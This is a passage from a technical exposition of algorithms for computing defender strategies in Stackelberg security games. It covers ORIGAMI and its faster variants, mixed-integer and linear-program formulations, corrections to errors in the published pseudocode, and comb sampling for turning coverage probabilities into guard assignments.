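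As Lerma and colleagues explain, the defender's coverage must therefore meet two conditions. It must make the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, and it must have the largest attack set among the coverage vectors that do this. In the three-target game, every row of the table gives the attacker a best payoff of 5, so the first condition does not distinguish between them. When no target has a permanent guard, the first condition is enough, because only one coverage vector reduces the attacker's best payoff to its lowest level. This is why Korzhyk and colleagues' uniqueness result excludes games where a covered payoff equals that level.

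### Faster searches

ORIGAMI works through the list from the top. Kiekintveld and colleagues mention in a footnote that a binary search over the size of the attack set would be faster, and Shi and colleagues wrote such a version, ORIGAMI-BS. It starts with a middle size and halves the range of possible sizes at each step. For a trial set of the first k targets, it calculates u and the coverages from the formula. If a target in the set would need negative coverage, the set is too large. If u is lower than the uncovered payoff of the next target, the set is too small. With 1,000 targets, about 10 trials are enough, while ORIGAMI may need 999 rounds. Each trial takes O(n) steps, so the total is O(n log n).

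The difference is trivial for a single game with a few hundred targets, but it matters when another algorithm has to solve thousands of games. For example, Shi and colleagues consider a defender who can choose each of the attacker's payoffs within a given range. They solve this problem by running ORIGAMI-BS once for each target the attacker might strike, in O(n² log n) time. ASPEN, a program for games where guards cover whole schedules, also relies on a fast solver. According to *Additive Security Games*, it uses ORIGAMI to calculate bounds that let it discard groups of strategies without examining each one.

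Lerma and colleagues published two further methods. One of them takes linear time, O(n), but it requires that the attacker gets 0 from every guarded target. It avoids sorting, and works by repeatedly splitting the targets at their median:

1. Take the median uncovered payoff among the undecided targets (at first, all of them).
2. Form a trial set from the undecided targets at or above the median, together with any targets that earlier rounds have already put in the attack set.
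3. Calculate u for the trial set. With covered payoffs of 0, this is the number of targets in the set, minus m, divided by the sum of 1 / a_t.
4. If u is lower than the highest uncovered payoff among the undecided targets below the median, the trial set is too small. All its members belong in the attack set, and only the targets below the median remain undecided.
5. If u is higher than the lowest uncovered payoff in the upper half, the trial set is too large. The targets below the median are out, and the upper half remains undecided.
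6. If neither is true, u is the right level.

The game from the previous section has one guard and three targets worth 6, 4 and 3. The median is 4, so the trial set contains the targets worth 6 and 4, and u = 1 / (1/6 + 1/4) = 2.4. The third target is worth 3 without a guard, which is more than 2.4, so the set is too small. Adding that target gives the level already found, about 2.67. No undecided targets remain below the median, and 2.67 is less than 3, so the search ends. The number of undecided targets roughly halves in each round, and the work in each round is proportional to that number, so the total work is at most proportional to n + n/2 + n/4 + …, which is less than 2n.

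The method also assumes that no target needs a permanent guard. In this special case, that is always true if there are fewer guards than targets, because a target worth 0 when guarded reaches a coverage of 1 only when u is 0, and then every target would need its own guard.

The other method of Lerma and colleagues handles any covered payoffs in O(n log n) time. It sorts all 2n of the attacker's payoffs, covered and uncovered, in one list. While u stays between two neighbouring values on this list, no target switches between zero, partial and full coverage, so the total required coverage is a linear function of u. The method sets that total equal to m, solves for u, and checks whether the solution lies between the two values. If the solution is below them, the search moves to a lower interval, and if it is above them, to a higher one. Each step halves the number of intervals left, so 100 targets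 take about eight steps.

In the three-target game, the sorted payoffs are 10, 8, 6, 5, 0 and 0. Between 5 and 6, all three targets have part-time coverage, and solving for u gives 4.07, which is below the zone. Between 0 and 5, X has a permanent guard, and the equation is

1 + (8 − u) / 8 + (6 − u) / 6 = 2,

which gives u = 24/7, or about 3.43. This lies in the zone, but it is the wasteful strategy, with coverages of 1, 4/7 and 3/7 and a payoff of −4 for the defender.

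Lerma and colleagues add a last step for such cases. It starts with the highest covered payoff among the targets with permanent guards, here 5. For each other target, it calculates the coverage that would make an attack there worth 5 to the attacker, and lowers the coverage to that amount if the defender would rather have the attack there than at X. An attack on Z would give the defender −4/3, which is better than −4 at X, so Z's coverage drops from 3/7 to 1/6. An attack on Y would give −5, so its coverage stays at 4/7. The defender gets −4/3, as with ORIGAMI, although the coverage of Y is different.

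### The same calculation as a mixed-integer program

Kiekintveld and colleagues also wrote the method as a mixed-integer program, ORIGAMI-MILP, which any standard solver can handle. Each target has its coverage c_t and a second unknown, g_t, which is 1 if the target is in the attack set and 0 if it is not. The program minimises u under these constraints:

- The coverages add up to at most m, and each c_t lies between 0 and g_t.
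- a_t − c_t × (a_t − b_t) ≤ u for every target.
- u − (a_t − c_t × (a_t − b_t)) ≤ (1 − g_t) × Z for every target, where Z is a number larger than any difference between two of the attacker's payoffs.

The second constraint means that no attack is worth more than u. If g_t is 1, the right-hand side of the third constraint is 0, which means the attack is worth at least u, so it is worth exactly u. If g_t is 0, the Z term makes the third constraint hold automatically, but the first constraint rules out any coverage of the target. Every target is therefore either worth exactly u or has no coverage.

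In the four-target game, the solver finds u = 3, with g_t equal to 1 for A, B and C and 0 for D. Setting g_t to 1 for D would require an attack on D to be worth 3, but it is worth only 1 even when D is unguarded. In the three-target game, the solver finds u = 5 and cannot assign the idle guard time to Y or Z. Covering Y with probability 4/7 would require Y to be in the attack set, where an attack must be worth 5, but at that coverage an attack on Y is worth only 3.43.

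ORIGAMI-MILP does not use the defender's payoffs, but Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that in the simple game every solution it finds is also optimal for ERASER, their other mixed-integer program, which maximises the defender's payoff directly.

The integer variables in ORIGAMI-MILP only prevent excess coverage. Removing them and the third constraint leaves a linear program that still finds the right u but may return a coverage vector with excess coverage if a target has a permanent guard. The defender can fix this by keeping u and recalculating the coverages from the indifference equation.

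### Errors in the published algorithms

In the text of the 2009 paper that circulates online, both of ORIGAMI's stopping tests are wrong, so anyone who copies the pseudocode line by line is likely to get wrong answers. The variable covBound starts at −∞ and holds the highest covered payoff among the targets that have reached full coverage. The first test stops the loop if covBound ≥ −∞, which is always true. It should use > in place of ≥, and so should a later line that checks covBound again after the loop. The second test stops the loop if the guard time needed for the next target is less than or equal to the time left. It should stop the loop if the time needed is greater than the time left, as Kiekintveld and colleagues describe in the paragraphs below the pseudocode. The signs may have changed when someone converted the file to text.

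As the tests are written, the loop stops in its first round. In the four-target game, the attack set contains only A at that point, so the program puts the guard there permanently. The attacker strikes B, and the defender gets −6, no better than with the best fixed post.

The program still has an error after the signs are corrected. The loop sets covBound as soon as the next step would give some target full coverage, even if the guards would run out before that point. Suppose there is one guard and three targets with attacker payoffs (uncovered, covered) of (10, 5), (10, 0) and (1, 0). Lowering the first two targets to 1 would require a coverage of 1.8 at the first, so covBound becomes 5 and the loop ends. The program's last line then sets all coverages for a payoff level of 5, which takes 1.5 guards. The correct level is 20/3, with coverages of 2/3 and 1/3 at the first two targets. In the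 paper's prose description, the rule applies only once a target has a coverage of 1, which avoids this problem.

In the 2011 workshop version of Lerma and colleagues' median search, the formula for u subtracts the median, d, where it should subtract the number of guards, m. Their earlier draft uses m for both, and they seem to have replaced the letter everywhere when they renamed the median. In the game with targets worth 6, 4 and 3, the misprinted formula gives u = 0, so all three targets get a permanent guard, although there is only one guard.

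The median search can also run forever. When several targets have the same uncovered payoff, the median can be the lowest uncovered payoff among the undecided targets, so the upper half contains every undecided target. If the trial set is then too large, no target drops out and the next round repeats the last. Dropping the targets at the median too in that case fixes the problem, and is correct because u is above their uncovered payoff.

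The table lists errors in the O(n log n) method of Lerma and colleagues and in ORIGAMI-BS, along with any effect each has on the three-target game. The errors in the last step of the O(n log n) method also appear in the earlier draft, so renaming a letter did not cause them.

| Algorithm | As published | Correct version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(n log n) method, search | Uses the midpoint of the search where the number of guards belongs | Use m | Solves for the wrong amount of guard time |
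| O(n log n) method, search | Moves down if u is below the top of the zone, and up if u is above the bottom | Move down if u is below the bottom, and up if it is above the top | Rejects the right zone |
| O(n log n) method, last step | Calculates the reduced coverage from the defender's payoffs | Use the attacker's payoffs in the indifference equation | Coverages of 13/8 at Y and 7/4 at Z |
| O(n log n) method, last step | Compares the defender's payoff at a target with the attacker's payoff at X | Compare it with the defender's payoff at X | Leaves Z's coverage too high, so the defender gets −4 |
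| ORIGAMI-BS | Sets the lowest level to an uncovered payoff | Use the covered payoff | No guard at X, and a coverage of −1/4 at Y |
| ORIGAMI-BS | Never tries the set of all n targets | Try it if the smaller sets fail | No guard at Z, so the defender gets −2 |

The O(n log n) method also ends its sorted list with a 0, which assumes that none of the attacker's payoffs is negative. In the four-target game, all the covered payoffs are negative. Adding 4 to each of the attacker's payoffs makes them all nonnegative without changing any coverage.

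### A corrected procedure

Most of these errors concern targets with permanent guards, which are easier to deal with at the start. Let F be the attacker's highest covered payoff among the targets. The attacker can always get at least F, so the level cannot fall below it, and at any level above F no target needs a permanent guard. The defender can therefore first check whether there are enough guards to reach F.

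1. Find F, and add up the required coverages at u = F. If the total is at most m, the level is F. Go to step 4.
2. Otherwise, sort the targets by uncovered payoff, highest first, and start with a set that contains only the first target.
3. Calculate u from the formula for the attack set. If the next target's uncovered payoff is at least u, add that target and repeat this step. Otherwise, or if no targets remain, u is the attacker's level.
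4. Give each target its required coverage at u.
5. Among the targets with an uncovered payoff of at least u, find the one where an attack gives the defender the highest expected payoff. The attacker strikes this target.
6. If guard time is left over, leave it idle or spend it on other targets.

In the four-target game, F is −1. Reaching it would take coverages of 0.9, 0.7, 1 and 1, or 3.6 guards, so the procedure continues. Step 3 gives u = −2 for {A}, 2 for {A, B} and 3 for {A, B, C}. D is worth only 1, so the level is 3. In the three-target game, F is 5 and the required coverages add up to 37/24, so two guards are enough. In the game that ORIGAMI gets wrong even with the right signs, F is also 5, but reaching it would take 1.5 guards, and step 3 gives u = 5 for the first target alone and 20/3 for the first two.

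Adding a target in step 3 changes only two running totals, the sum of a_t / (a_t − b_t) and the sum of 1 / (a_t − b_t). Sorting the targets takes O(n log n) time and the remaining steps take linear time, so the total is O(n log n).

A median search can replace the sorting. The defender takes the median uncovered payoff among the undecided targets and adds up the coverages required at that level. If the total is more than m, the level must be higher than the median, so every target at or below the median drops out. Otherwise, every target at or above the median belongs in the attack set. In the four-target game, taking the lower of the two middle payoffs, the median is 4 and the total is 0.6, so A, B and C are in. Only D is then undecided, and lowering the level to 1 would take 1.8 guards, so D is out. Each round at least halves the undecided targets, and the defender keeps running totals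 to avoid revisiting the others, so the search takes linear time even when the covered payoffs are not 0.

### Checking the answer

A defender who uses someone else's program can check its output without examining the code. There are four conditions:

- Every coverage lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most m.
- No attack is worth more than u to the attacker.
- An attack on any target with some coverage is worth exactly u.
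- Either the coverages add up to m, or a target with a coverage of 1 is worth u.

Any coverage vector that meets all four conditions is optimal, whichever program produced it. The second and third conditions ensure that every target has exactly the coverage it requires at u. The last ensures that the defender cannot lower u further, because either all the guards are in use or one target is worth u to the attacker even with a permanent guard. The proof in the previous section then applies.

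The misprinted version of ORIGAMI fails the third condition in the four-target game, since A has a permanent guard and is worth −2, while B is worth 6. The wasteful strategy in the three-target game also fails it, because Y and Z have coverage but are worth only 3.43. Some optimal vectors fail this condition too. If the defender assigns the leftover guard time to Y, Y is worth less than u, but the defender still gets −4/3. The check is therefore best done before the defender assigns the leftover time.

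Rounding can also wrongly exclude a target from the attack set, because computers store most fractions only approximately. In the game with targets worth 4, 4 and 2, the exact level is 2. If a program calculates it as 2.0000000001, step 5 leaves out the third target, and the program may report a much lower payoff for the defender than the true one. Comparing uncovered payoffs with u minus a tiny margin, or calculating in exact fractions, avoids this.

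## Solving one linear program per target

The indifference calculation relies on the assumptions of the simple game, so it can fail if a rule ties the coverage of several targets together, if the guards have different abilities, or if a guard makes some target more attractive to the attacker. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method that works for any finite game in which a leader commits to a lottery and one follower replies. In a security game, the defender finds, for each target, the best strategy among those that make attacking that target a best response, then uses the best of these strategies.

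This cannot miss the best commitment. Every commitment makes at least one target a best response, so the defender considers it at least once.

### The general program

For a chosen target t*, the unknowns are the probabilities of the possible guard assignments. The linear program maximises the defender's expected payoff from an attack on t*, subject to these constraints:

- For every other target t, an attack on t is worth no more to the attacker, on average over the lottery, than an attack on t*.
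- The probabilities add up to 1.
- No probability is negative.

The first constraint implements the strong tie-breaking rule by allowing ties. If it required t* to be strictly better than every other target, the program would often have no optimal solution, as under the weak rule.

The two-action game mentioned earlier, in which commitment raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2.5, is small enough to solve by hand. The leader plays a with probability p and b otherwise. The leader gets 1 from a and 0 from b if the follower replies "left", and 3 from a and 2 from b if the follower replies "right". The follower gets 1 for answering a with "left" or b with "right", and 0 otherwise. "Left" is a best response when p is at least 0.5, and the leader then gets p, which is at most 1, at p = 1. "Right" is a best response when p is at most 0.5, and the leader then gets 2 + p, which is at most 2.5, at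 p = 0.5. The leader chooses p = 0.5 because 2.5 is the higher payoff.

### The compact program

The general program has one unknown for every guard assignment, which makes it impractical for large security games. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, use the coverage probabilities as unknowns instead. When the guards are interchangeable, the program for t* maximises the defender's expected payoff from an attack on t*, subject to these constraints:

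- Each c_t lies between 0 and 1.
- The coverages add up to at most m.
- For every target t, a_t − c_t × (a_t − b_t) is no greater than the same expression for t*.

With 100 targets there are now 100 programs, each with 100 unknowns. In the four-target game, the program for C is to maximise −2 + 5c_C subject to

8 − 10c_A ≤ 4 − 5c_C
6 − 10c_B ≤ 4 − 5c_C
1 − 2c_D ≤ 4 − 5c_C
c_A + c_B + c_C + c_D ≤ 1

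with every coverage between 0 and 1. The first line means that c_A must be at least 0.4 + 0.5c_C, and the second that c_B must be at least 0.2 + 0.5c_C. Together with c_C itself, that takes 0.6 + 2c_C of the guard's time, so c_C can be at most 0.2. The other three programs work the same way.

| Target the attacker is to strike | Highest possible coverage there | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −4 |
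| B | 0.3 | −3 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 |
| D | No solution | None |

The program for D has no solution. An attack on D is worth at most 1 to the attacker, and lowering the attacker's expected payoffs at A, B and C to 1 would take 1.8 guards, more than the defender has. The defender therefore uses the solution to the program for C, which gives A, B, C and D coverages of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.

### Where the indifference equations reappear

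A constraint is binding if its two sides are equal at the solution. In the program for C, the constraints for A and B bind, and so does the limit on guard time. The constraint for D does not, since an attack on D is worth 1 and an attack on C is worth 3. If u stands for 4 − 5c_C, the binding constraints are

8 − 10c_A = u, 6 − 10c_B = u, 4 − 5c_C = u, and c_A + c_B + c_C = 1.

These are the indifference equations for A, B and C and the condition that the guard is fully used. A linear programming solver has to find which constraints bind, whereas the indifference method finds them by sorting the targets. The same constraints bind in the programs for A and B, so all three programs return the same coverages and differ only in which of the defender's payoffs they return.

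Solvers also report the value to the defender, per unit, of relaxing a binding constraint. In the program for C, the value for the limit on guard time is 2.5 per guard. This matches the earlier calculation that a tenth of a guard would add 0.05 to the coverage of C, which is worth 0.25 to the defender. The value stays at 2.5 until the defender has 1.8 guards, when D enters the attack set.

In the simple game, no strategy can lead the attacker to strike a target outside the attack set that ORIGAMI finds, so the defender can skip the programs for those targets, such as D. Each remaining program gives its target the coverage that makes it worth u to the attacker. The indifference equations give the same coverage, so the defender can solve them instead.

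Part of this shortcut still works when the defender's coverage must satisfy extra constraints. Constraints only remove coverage vectors, so if no coverage vector could lead the attacker to strike a target without them, none can with them. The defender can therefore run ORIGAMI without the constraints and then solve programs only for the targets in the resulting attack set. These programs may now return different coverages, so the defender has to solve each of them.

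### Side constraints

If a regulation requires the defender to guard D at least 10% of the time, the defender adds c_D ≥ 0.1 to every program and solves them again.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Attacker's expected payoff | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0.8 |
| Defender's expected payoff | −4.3 | −3.25 | −1.25 | −0.8 |

The attacker's level rises from 3 to 3.25, and the defender's payoff falls from −1 to −1.25.

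It matters that the rule goes into the program rather than the finished schedule. *ARMOR Security for Los Angeles International Airport* describes an interface that let police adjust or override the automated schedule to suit local constraints. If an officer took the 10% for D from the time at A, an attack on A would be worth 4 to the attacker, so the attacker would strike there and the defender would get −5.2. Taking it from B would give the defender −4, and taking it from C would give −1.5.

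Minimum coverage at a single target doesn't need a linear program, because the indifference method still works if each target gets the larger of its minimum and the coverage that indifference requires. For the rule about D, this means setting aside 0.1 of a guard and using m = 0.9 in the formula for u. The attack set then excludes any target whose coverage is above what the indifference equation gives.

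Such a rule can lower the defender's payoff. If the defender must guard C at least 40% of the time, an attack on C is worth at most 2 to the attacker. Making C a best response would then take 1.4 guards, so the program for C has no solution. The defender's best option is to cover A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.2. The attacker strikes B, and the defender gets −4. The extra protection for C lowers the defender's payoff by 3 because it drives the attacker away from C, where an attack does less harm.

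*Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations* (Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues, 2023) discusses a rule meant to prevent discrimination in police patrols. It groups targets by the type of population they represent and requires each group to get guards roughly in proportion to its size. With 10 guards, 100 targets and a permitted deviation of 20%, a group of 30 targets would get at least 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 guards, rounded down to 2, and at most 1.2 × 3 = 3.6, rounded up to 4. The rule adds two linear constraints per group to the compact program, and the resulting coverages are still implementable.

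When rules link the coverage of different targets, minimizing the attacker's payoff may not give the defender the best commitment. This happens in the earlier game, where one guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The linear programs can solve that game with the added constraints c_1 = c_2 and c_3 = c_4 = 1 − c_1. The program for target 1 finds the best commitment, worth 9.5 to the defender. The program for target 2 gives −2, and the programs for targets 3 and 4 have no solution.

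### Guards with different abilities

When some guards can work only at some targets, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr use one unknown for each guard and each target that the guard can cover. The unknown is the probability that this guard is at this target. For each guard, these probabilities add up to at most 1. For each target, they add up to c_t, which is also at most 1. The rest of the program stays the same. With 10 guards and 100 targets, there are at most 1,000 of these unknowns. The next section covers how to turn their values into a daily roster.

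Suppose the defender has two guards, a dog team that can work only at A or B and a patrol that can work only at C or D. The indifference method with m = 2 gives u of about 0.78 and coverages of 0.72, 0.52, 0.64 and 0.11, which would be worth about 1.22 to the defender. But covering A and B at those levels would take about 1.24 dog teams, and the defender has only one.

The program for C has the constraints c_A + c_B ≤ 1 for the dog team and c_C + c_D ≤ 1 for the patrol. To keep the attacker from preferring A or B to C, coverage must be at least 0.4 + 0.5c_C at A and 0.2 + 0.5c_C at B. The dog team can provide both only if c_C is at most 0.4. At c_C = 0.4, an attack on C gives the defender 0 and the attacker 2. The patrol has 60% of its time left, but if it spent more time at C, the attacker would switch to A or B.

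ERASER-C, an extension of ERASER by Kiekintveld and colleagues, counts guards by type instead of listing them individually, which keeps the program small when many guards have the same abilities.

### Payoffs that break the assumptions

The compact program never divides by a_t − b_t and does not require a guard to hurt the attacker. Some attackers, such as insurgents who aim to fight soldiers, want to meet guards. Suppose that in the four-target game an attack on D is worth 2 to the attacker without a guard and 7 with one. Everything else is unchanged, so the defender still gets −1 from an attack on D without a guard and 1 with one.

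| | Coverage of A, B, C, D | Attacker strikes | Attacker gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference method | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | C | 3 | −1 |
| Program for D | 0.2, 0, 0, 0.8 | D | 6 | 0.6 |

The indifference method stops at u = 3, as before, and leaves D out because an unguarded D is worth only 2. Guarding D raises its value to the attacker. With a guard there 80% of the time, an attack on D is worth 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. An unguarded B is also worth 6, and covering A with probability 0.2 lowers its value to 6. The attacker is therefore willing to strike D, which is usually guarded, and both players do better than under the indifference solution. The proof that no other strategy beats the indifference solution fails here because it assumes that guarding a target can only lower its value to the attacker.

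The assumption can also fail for the defender's payoffs. Suppose the attacker's payoffs are the original ones, but a guard at C makes an attack there worse for the defender, −5 instead of −2, perhaps because it leads to a shoot-out in a crowded hall. The indifference method ignores the defender's payoffs, so it still covers C with probability 0.2, and the defender gets −2.6. The linear program for C sets c_C to 0. Coverage of at least 0.4 at A and 0.2 at B is enough to keep the attacker at C, which gives the defender −2. Splitting the guard's time evenly between A and B is therefore one of the best strategies here, although it was a mistake in the original game.

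If a guard makes no difference to the attacker at some target, a_t equals b_t, and solving the indifference equation for that target's coverage requires dividing by zero. In the linear program, the coverage has a coefficient of zero in the attacker's constraint.

### Merging the programs into one

Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) showed in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* that a single linear program can replace the separate ones for each target. In *A study of general and security Stackelberg game formulations*, Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues derived the version that uses coverage probabilities.

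The idea is to give each target's program a weight. Let q_j be the weight on the program for target j, and let y_tj be the coverage of target t in that program multiplied by q_j. The merged program maximises the weighted sum of the defender's payoffs, which is the sum over all j of

(defender's uncovered payoff at j) × q_j + (defender's covered payoff at j − uncovered payoff at j) × y_jj

subject to these constraints:

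- The weights q_j are not negative and add up to 1.
- Each y_tj lies between 0 and q_j.
- For each j, the y_tj add up to at most m × q_j.
- For each j and t, a_t × q_j − (a_t − b_t) × y_tj is no greater than a_j × q_j − (a_j − b_j) × y_jj.

If q_C is 1 and the other weights are 0, only the program for C remains. If q_C is 0, all the unknowns for C are 0 and its constraints hold trivially. The weight on D must be 0, because otherwise dividing the y_tD by q_D would give a solution to the program for D, which has no solution. The objective is then at most −4q_A − 3q_B − q_C, which is highest when all the weight is on C. In general, the defender can move weight from a worse program to a better one without breaking any constraint, so some optimal solution puts all the weight on a single target.

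Side constraints carry over if the defender also multiplies them by the weights. The rule about D becomes y_Dj ≥ 0.1 × q_j for every j.

The merged program can be read as a lottery over pairs of actions, one for each player. The leader draws a pair, plays the first action and recommends the second to the follower. The constraints ensure that the follower never gains by ignoring the recommendation. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator gives both players recommendations, and neither gains by ignoring them. The merged program has the same constraints, except that it doesn't require the leader to be willing to follow the recommendation. Since dropping constraints cannot lower the maximum, commitment is worth at least as much to the leader as any correlated equilibrium. This is Conitzer and Korzhyk's short proof of a result of von Stengel and Zamir.

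With one follower, the leader can always make the same recommendation, so the follower learns nothing from it. With more followers, the recommendations can matter. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, the manager of a wildlife refuge wants a lion to come into the open, the lion wants to avoid people, and a photographer wants to find the lion. The manager tosses a coin to decide which of two open places to go to, sends the lion to the other one, and tells the photographer to stay at home. If the manager always went to the same place, the photographer would know where to look, and the lion could not always come out.

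### ERASER and its large constant

Kiekintveld and colleagues had already combined the programs in 2009, by a different route. Their mixed-integer program, ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of Security Resources), has one set of coverages and lets the solver choose the target. Each target has an unknown q_t that equals 1 if the attacker strikes it and 0 if not. ERASER maximises the defender's payoff, d, under these constraints:

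- Exactly one q_t is 1.
- Each c_t lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most m.
- For every target, d minus the defender's expected payoff there is at most (1 − q_t) × Z.
- For every target, u minus the attacker's expected payoff there is at least 0 and at most (1 − q_t) × Z.

As in ORIGAMI-MILP, a large enough constant Z ensures that the upper limits on d and u have an effect only at the target under attack. There, d cannot exceed the defender's payoff and u must equal the attacker's payoff. The attack must be a best response, because u cannot be below the attacker's payoff at any target.

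The minimum Z depends on the payoffs. In the four-target game, the defender gets −1 from an attack on C, which is 3 more than from an attack on A, so Z must be at least 3. The next table gives ERASER's answers for smaller values of Z.

| Z | Coverage of A, B, C, D | Payoff that ERASER reports | Defender's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No solution | None | None |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | −2 | −1 |
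| 2.5 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18, 0 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| 3 or more | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | −1 | −1 |

With Z = 2.5, the solver returns a strategy that looks reasonable but wastes guard time at A, where the constraint that should be switched off still limits d.

A common safeguard is to check whether any constraint has reached its constant and, if so, increase the constant and solve again. This would work for Z = 2.5 but isn't reliable in general. *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms* (Pineda and Morales, 2018) gives a small leader–follower problem in which the leader chooses x between 0 and 2, and the follower then chooses the smallest y ≥ 0 that satisfies x − 0.01y ≤ 1. The leader gets x + y, so the best choice is x = 2, which forces y up to 100 and yields 102. When one constant was set to 50 instead of at least 100, the solver returned x = 1 and a payoff of 1. No constraint had reached its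 constant, so the safeguard did not detect the error.

The constant in that example limits a quantity that is hard to bound in advance, whereas ERASER's constants only have to exceed differences between payoffs, which the defender already knows. Casorrán and colleagues give the smallest safe value for each constraint. For the constraint on d at a given target, it is the defender's highest payoff in the game minus their lowest payoff at that target. In the four-target game this is 14 for A, 10 for B, 6 for C and 5 for D. The constants for the attacker's constraints follow the same rule with the attacker's payoffs, and are 10, 12, 9 and 9.

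A constant that is much too large keeps the right answer feasible but makes it harder to find. Solvers usually start by letting each q_t take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimum is an upper bound on the true one. They then fix some of the q_t at 0 or 1 and use the new bounds to discard cases that cannot contain the best solution. Fractional q_t partly switch off every constraint, so a large constant makes the first bound loose. In the four-target game with Z = 100, that bound is 73.25, although the defender can never get more than 4. With the smallest safe constants, it is about 3.9. The true optimum is −1, which the merged program gives immediately.

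Rounding can also cause errors. Solvers accept a value as whole if it is close enough to a whole number, and *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, in the manual for the widely used solver Gurobi, gives the default margin as 0.00001. A q_t of 0.99999 therefore counts as 1, and with Z = 1,000,000 the constraints for that target have 10 units of slack. In the four-target game, a solver could then accept a solution with coverages of 0.1 at A and 0.9 at B, an attack on B, and a defender payoff of 13. The attacker would actually strike A, and the defender would get −8.8. With Z = 14, the slack is only 0.00014. Gurobi also lets users state an if-then condition directly, without a constant such as Z, which can be more accurate but often takes longer.

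Experiments with a related problem show the trade-off on a smaller scale. In *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018), setting the constant to 1,000 increased the share of games in which the solver found a feasible solution from 94% to 97%, but made the bounds slightly worse. *OptArgus* (2026), which describes a system for finding errors in optimisation programs that language models write, classifies a constant that is far too large or too small as a separate type of error.

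These constants are still common. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) uses them to express the attacker's best response when the attacker's options change over time. The merged program avoids them, and with one attacker type it also needs no integer variables. With several types it does need integer variables, but its bounds are still much tighter than ERASER's. In Casorrán and colleagues' random games with 2 to 12 attacker types, ERASER's first bound exceeded the true optimum by 205% on average, while the merged program's exceeded it by 1.7%.

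## Turning coverage probabilities into guard assignments

The methods described so far return a coverage vector, but the defender must give each guard a specific assignment. The defender therefore needs a probability distribution over complete assignments that covers each target with its computed probability. If each guard can cover any one target, such a distribution always exists, and the defender can sample from it with a single random number. If a guard covers several targets at once, there may be no such distribution, and the computed coverage may be more than the guards can provide.

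### Guards who can each cover any one target

The defender can lay the targets end to end on a strip of length m, giving each target a length equal to its coverage probability. The defender then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and sends the m guards to the targets at the points r, r + 1, …, r + m − 1.

The three-target game has two guards, and the coverages of X, Y and Z are 1, 3/8 and 1/6. X takes up the strip from 0 to 1, Y from 1 to 1 3/8, and Z from 1 3/8 to 1 13/24. The rest of the strip, up to 2, is empty.

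| Random number r | Target at r | Target at r + 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3/8 | X | Y | 3/8 |
| 3/8 to 13/24 | X | Z | 1/6 |
| 13/24 to 1 | X | None | 11/24 |

The points are exactly 1 apart and no target is longer than 1, so two guards never land on the same target. The chance that some guard lands on a target equals the target's length, which is its coverage. This method therefore implements any coverage vector whose entries are between 0 and 1 and add up to at most m.

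*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes this method, called comb sampling, with buckets of height 1 instead of the strip. The paper notes that it uses at most n + 1 different assignments for n targets. With 100 targets and 10 guards, that is at most 101 of roughly 1.7 × 10^13 possible assignments.

Many other lotteries give the same coverage, and they are all equally good if the attacker knows only the frequencies, but not if the attacker can see part of the day's assignment. In Xu and colleagues' example, two guards protect four targets in a zero-sum game. The defender gets 1 for stopping an attack on target 1 or 2 and −2 for failing to, and gets 2 for stopping an attack on target 3 or 4 and −1 for failing to. The best coverage is 2/3 for targets 1 and 2 and 1/3 for targets 3 and 4, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 0. Suppose the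 attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard before choosing where to strike.

| Lottery | Coverage of the four targets | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, targets 3 and 4 with 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −4/3 |
| All six pairs, with 1 and 2 the most likely | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −8/9 |
| Target 1 always, with target 2 (5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | 1, 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | −1/3 |

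Under the lottery in the top row, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 can infer that targets 3 and 4 are unguarded. Spreading the probability over more pairs makes the sighting less informative. The best lottery always guards target 1, so seeing a guard there reveals nothing, but this requires different coverages. Xu and colleagues give a fast method for finding the best lottery when only a few targets can reveal information, as here. When any target can, the step that searches for better assignments becomes NP-hard, even though each guard covers only one target.

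An easy precaution is to shuffle the order of the targets on the strip before each draw. Comb sampling gives the right coverage in any order, so shuffling adds many possible assignments without changing the coverage. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) criticises the usual practice of computing lotteries with few assignments, and proposes using the lottery with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, among those with the right coverage.

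### Guards with different abilities

If some guards can work only at certain targets, the compact program gives the probability that each guard is at each target. Suppose it returns these values for two guards, the second of whom cannot work at target A.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Guard 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2 |

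The defender must draw the two guards' posts together, because separate draws would sometimes send both guards to the same place. Both would be at B with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so B would have a guard only 58% of the time instead of 70%.

The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that a lottery over guard assignments can produce the required coverage probabilities. It states that if a table contains numbers between 0 and 1 and no row or column adds up to more than 1, the table is a weighted average of tables of zeros and ones with at most one 1 in each row and column. Each of those zero-one tables is an assignment that sends no guard to two places and no two guards to one place, and its weight is the probability that the lottery picks it.

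To find the assignments, the defender removes them from the table one at a time:

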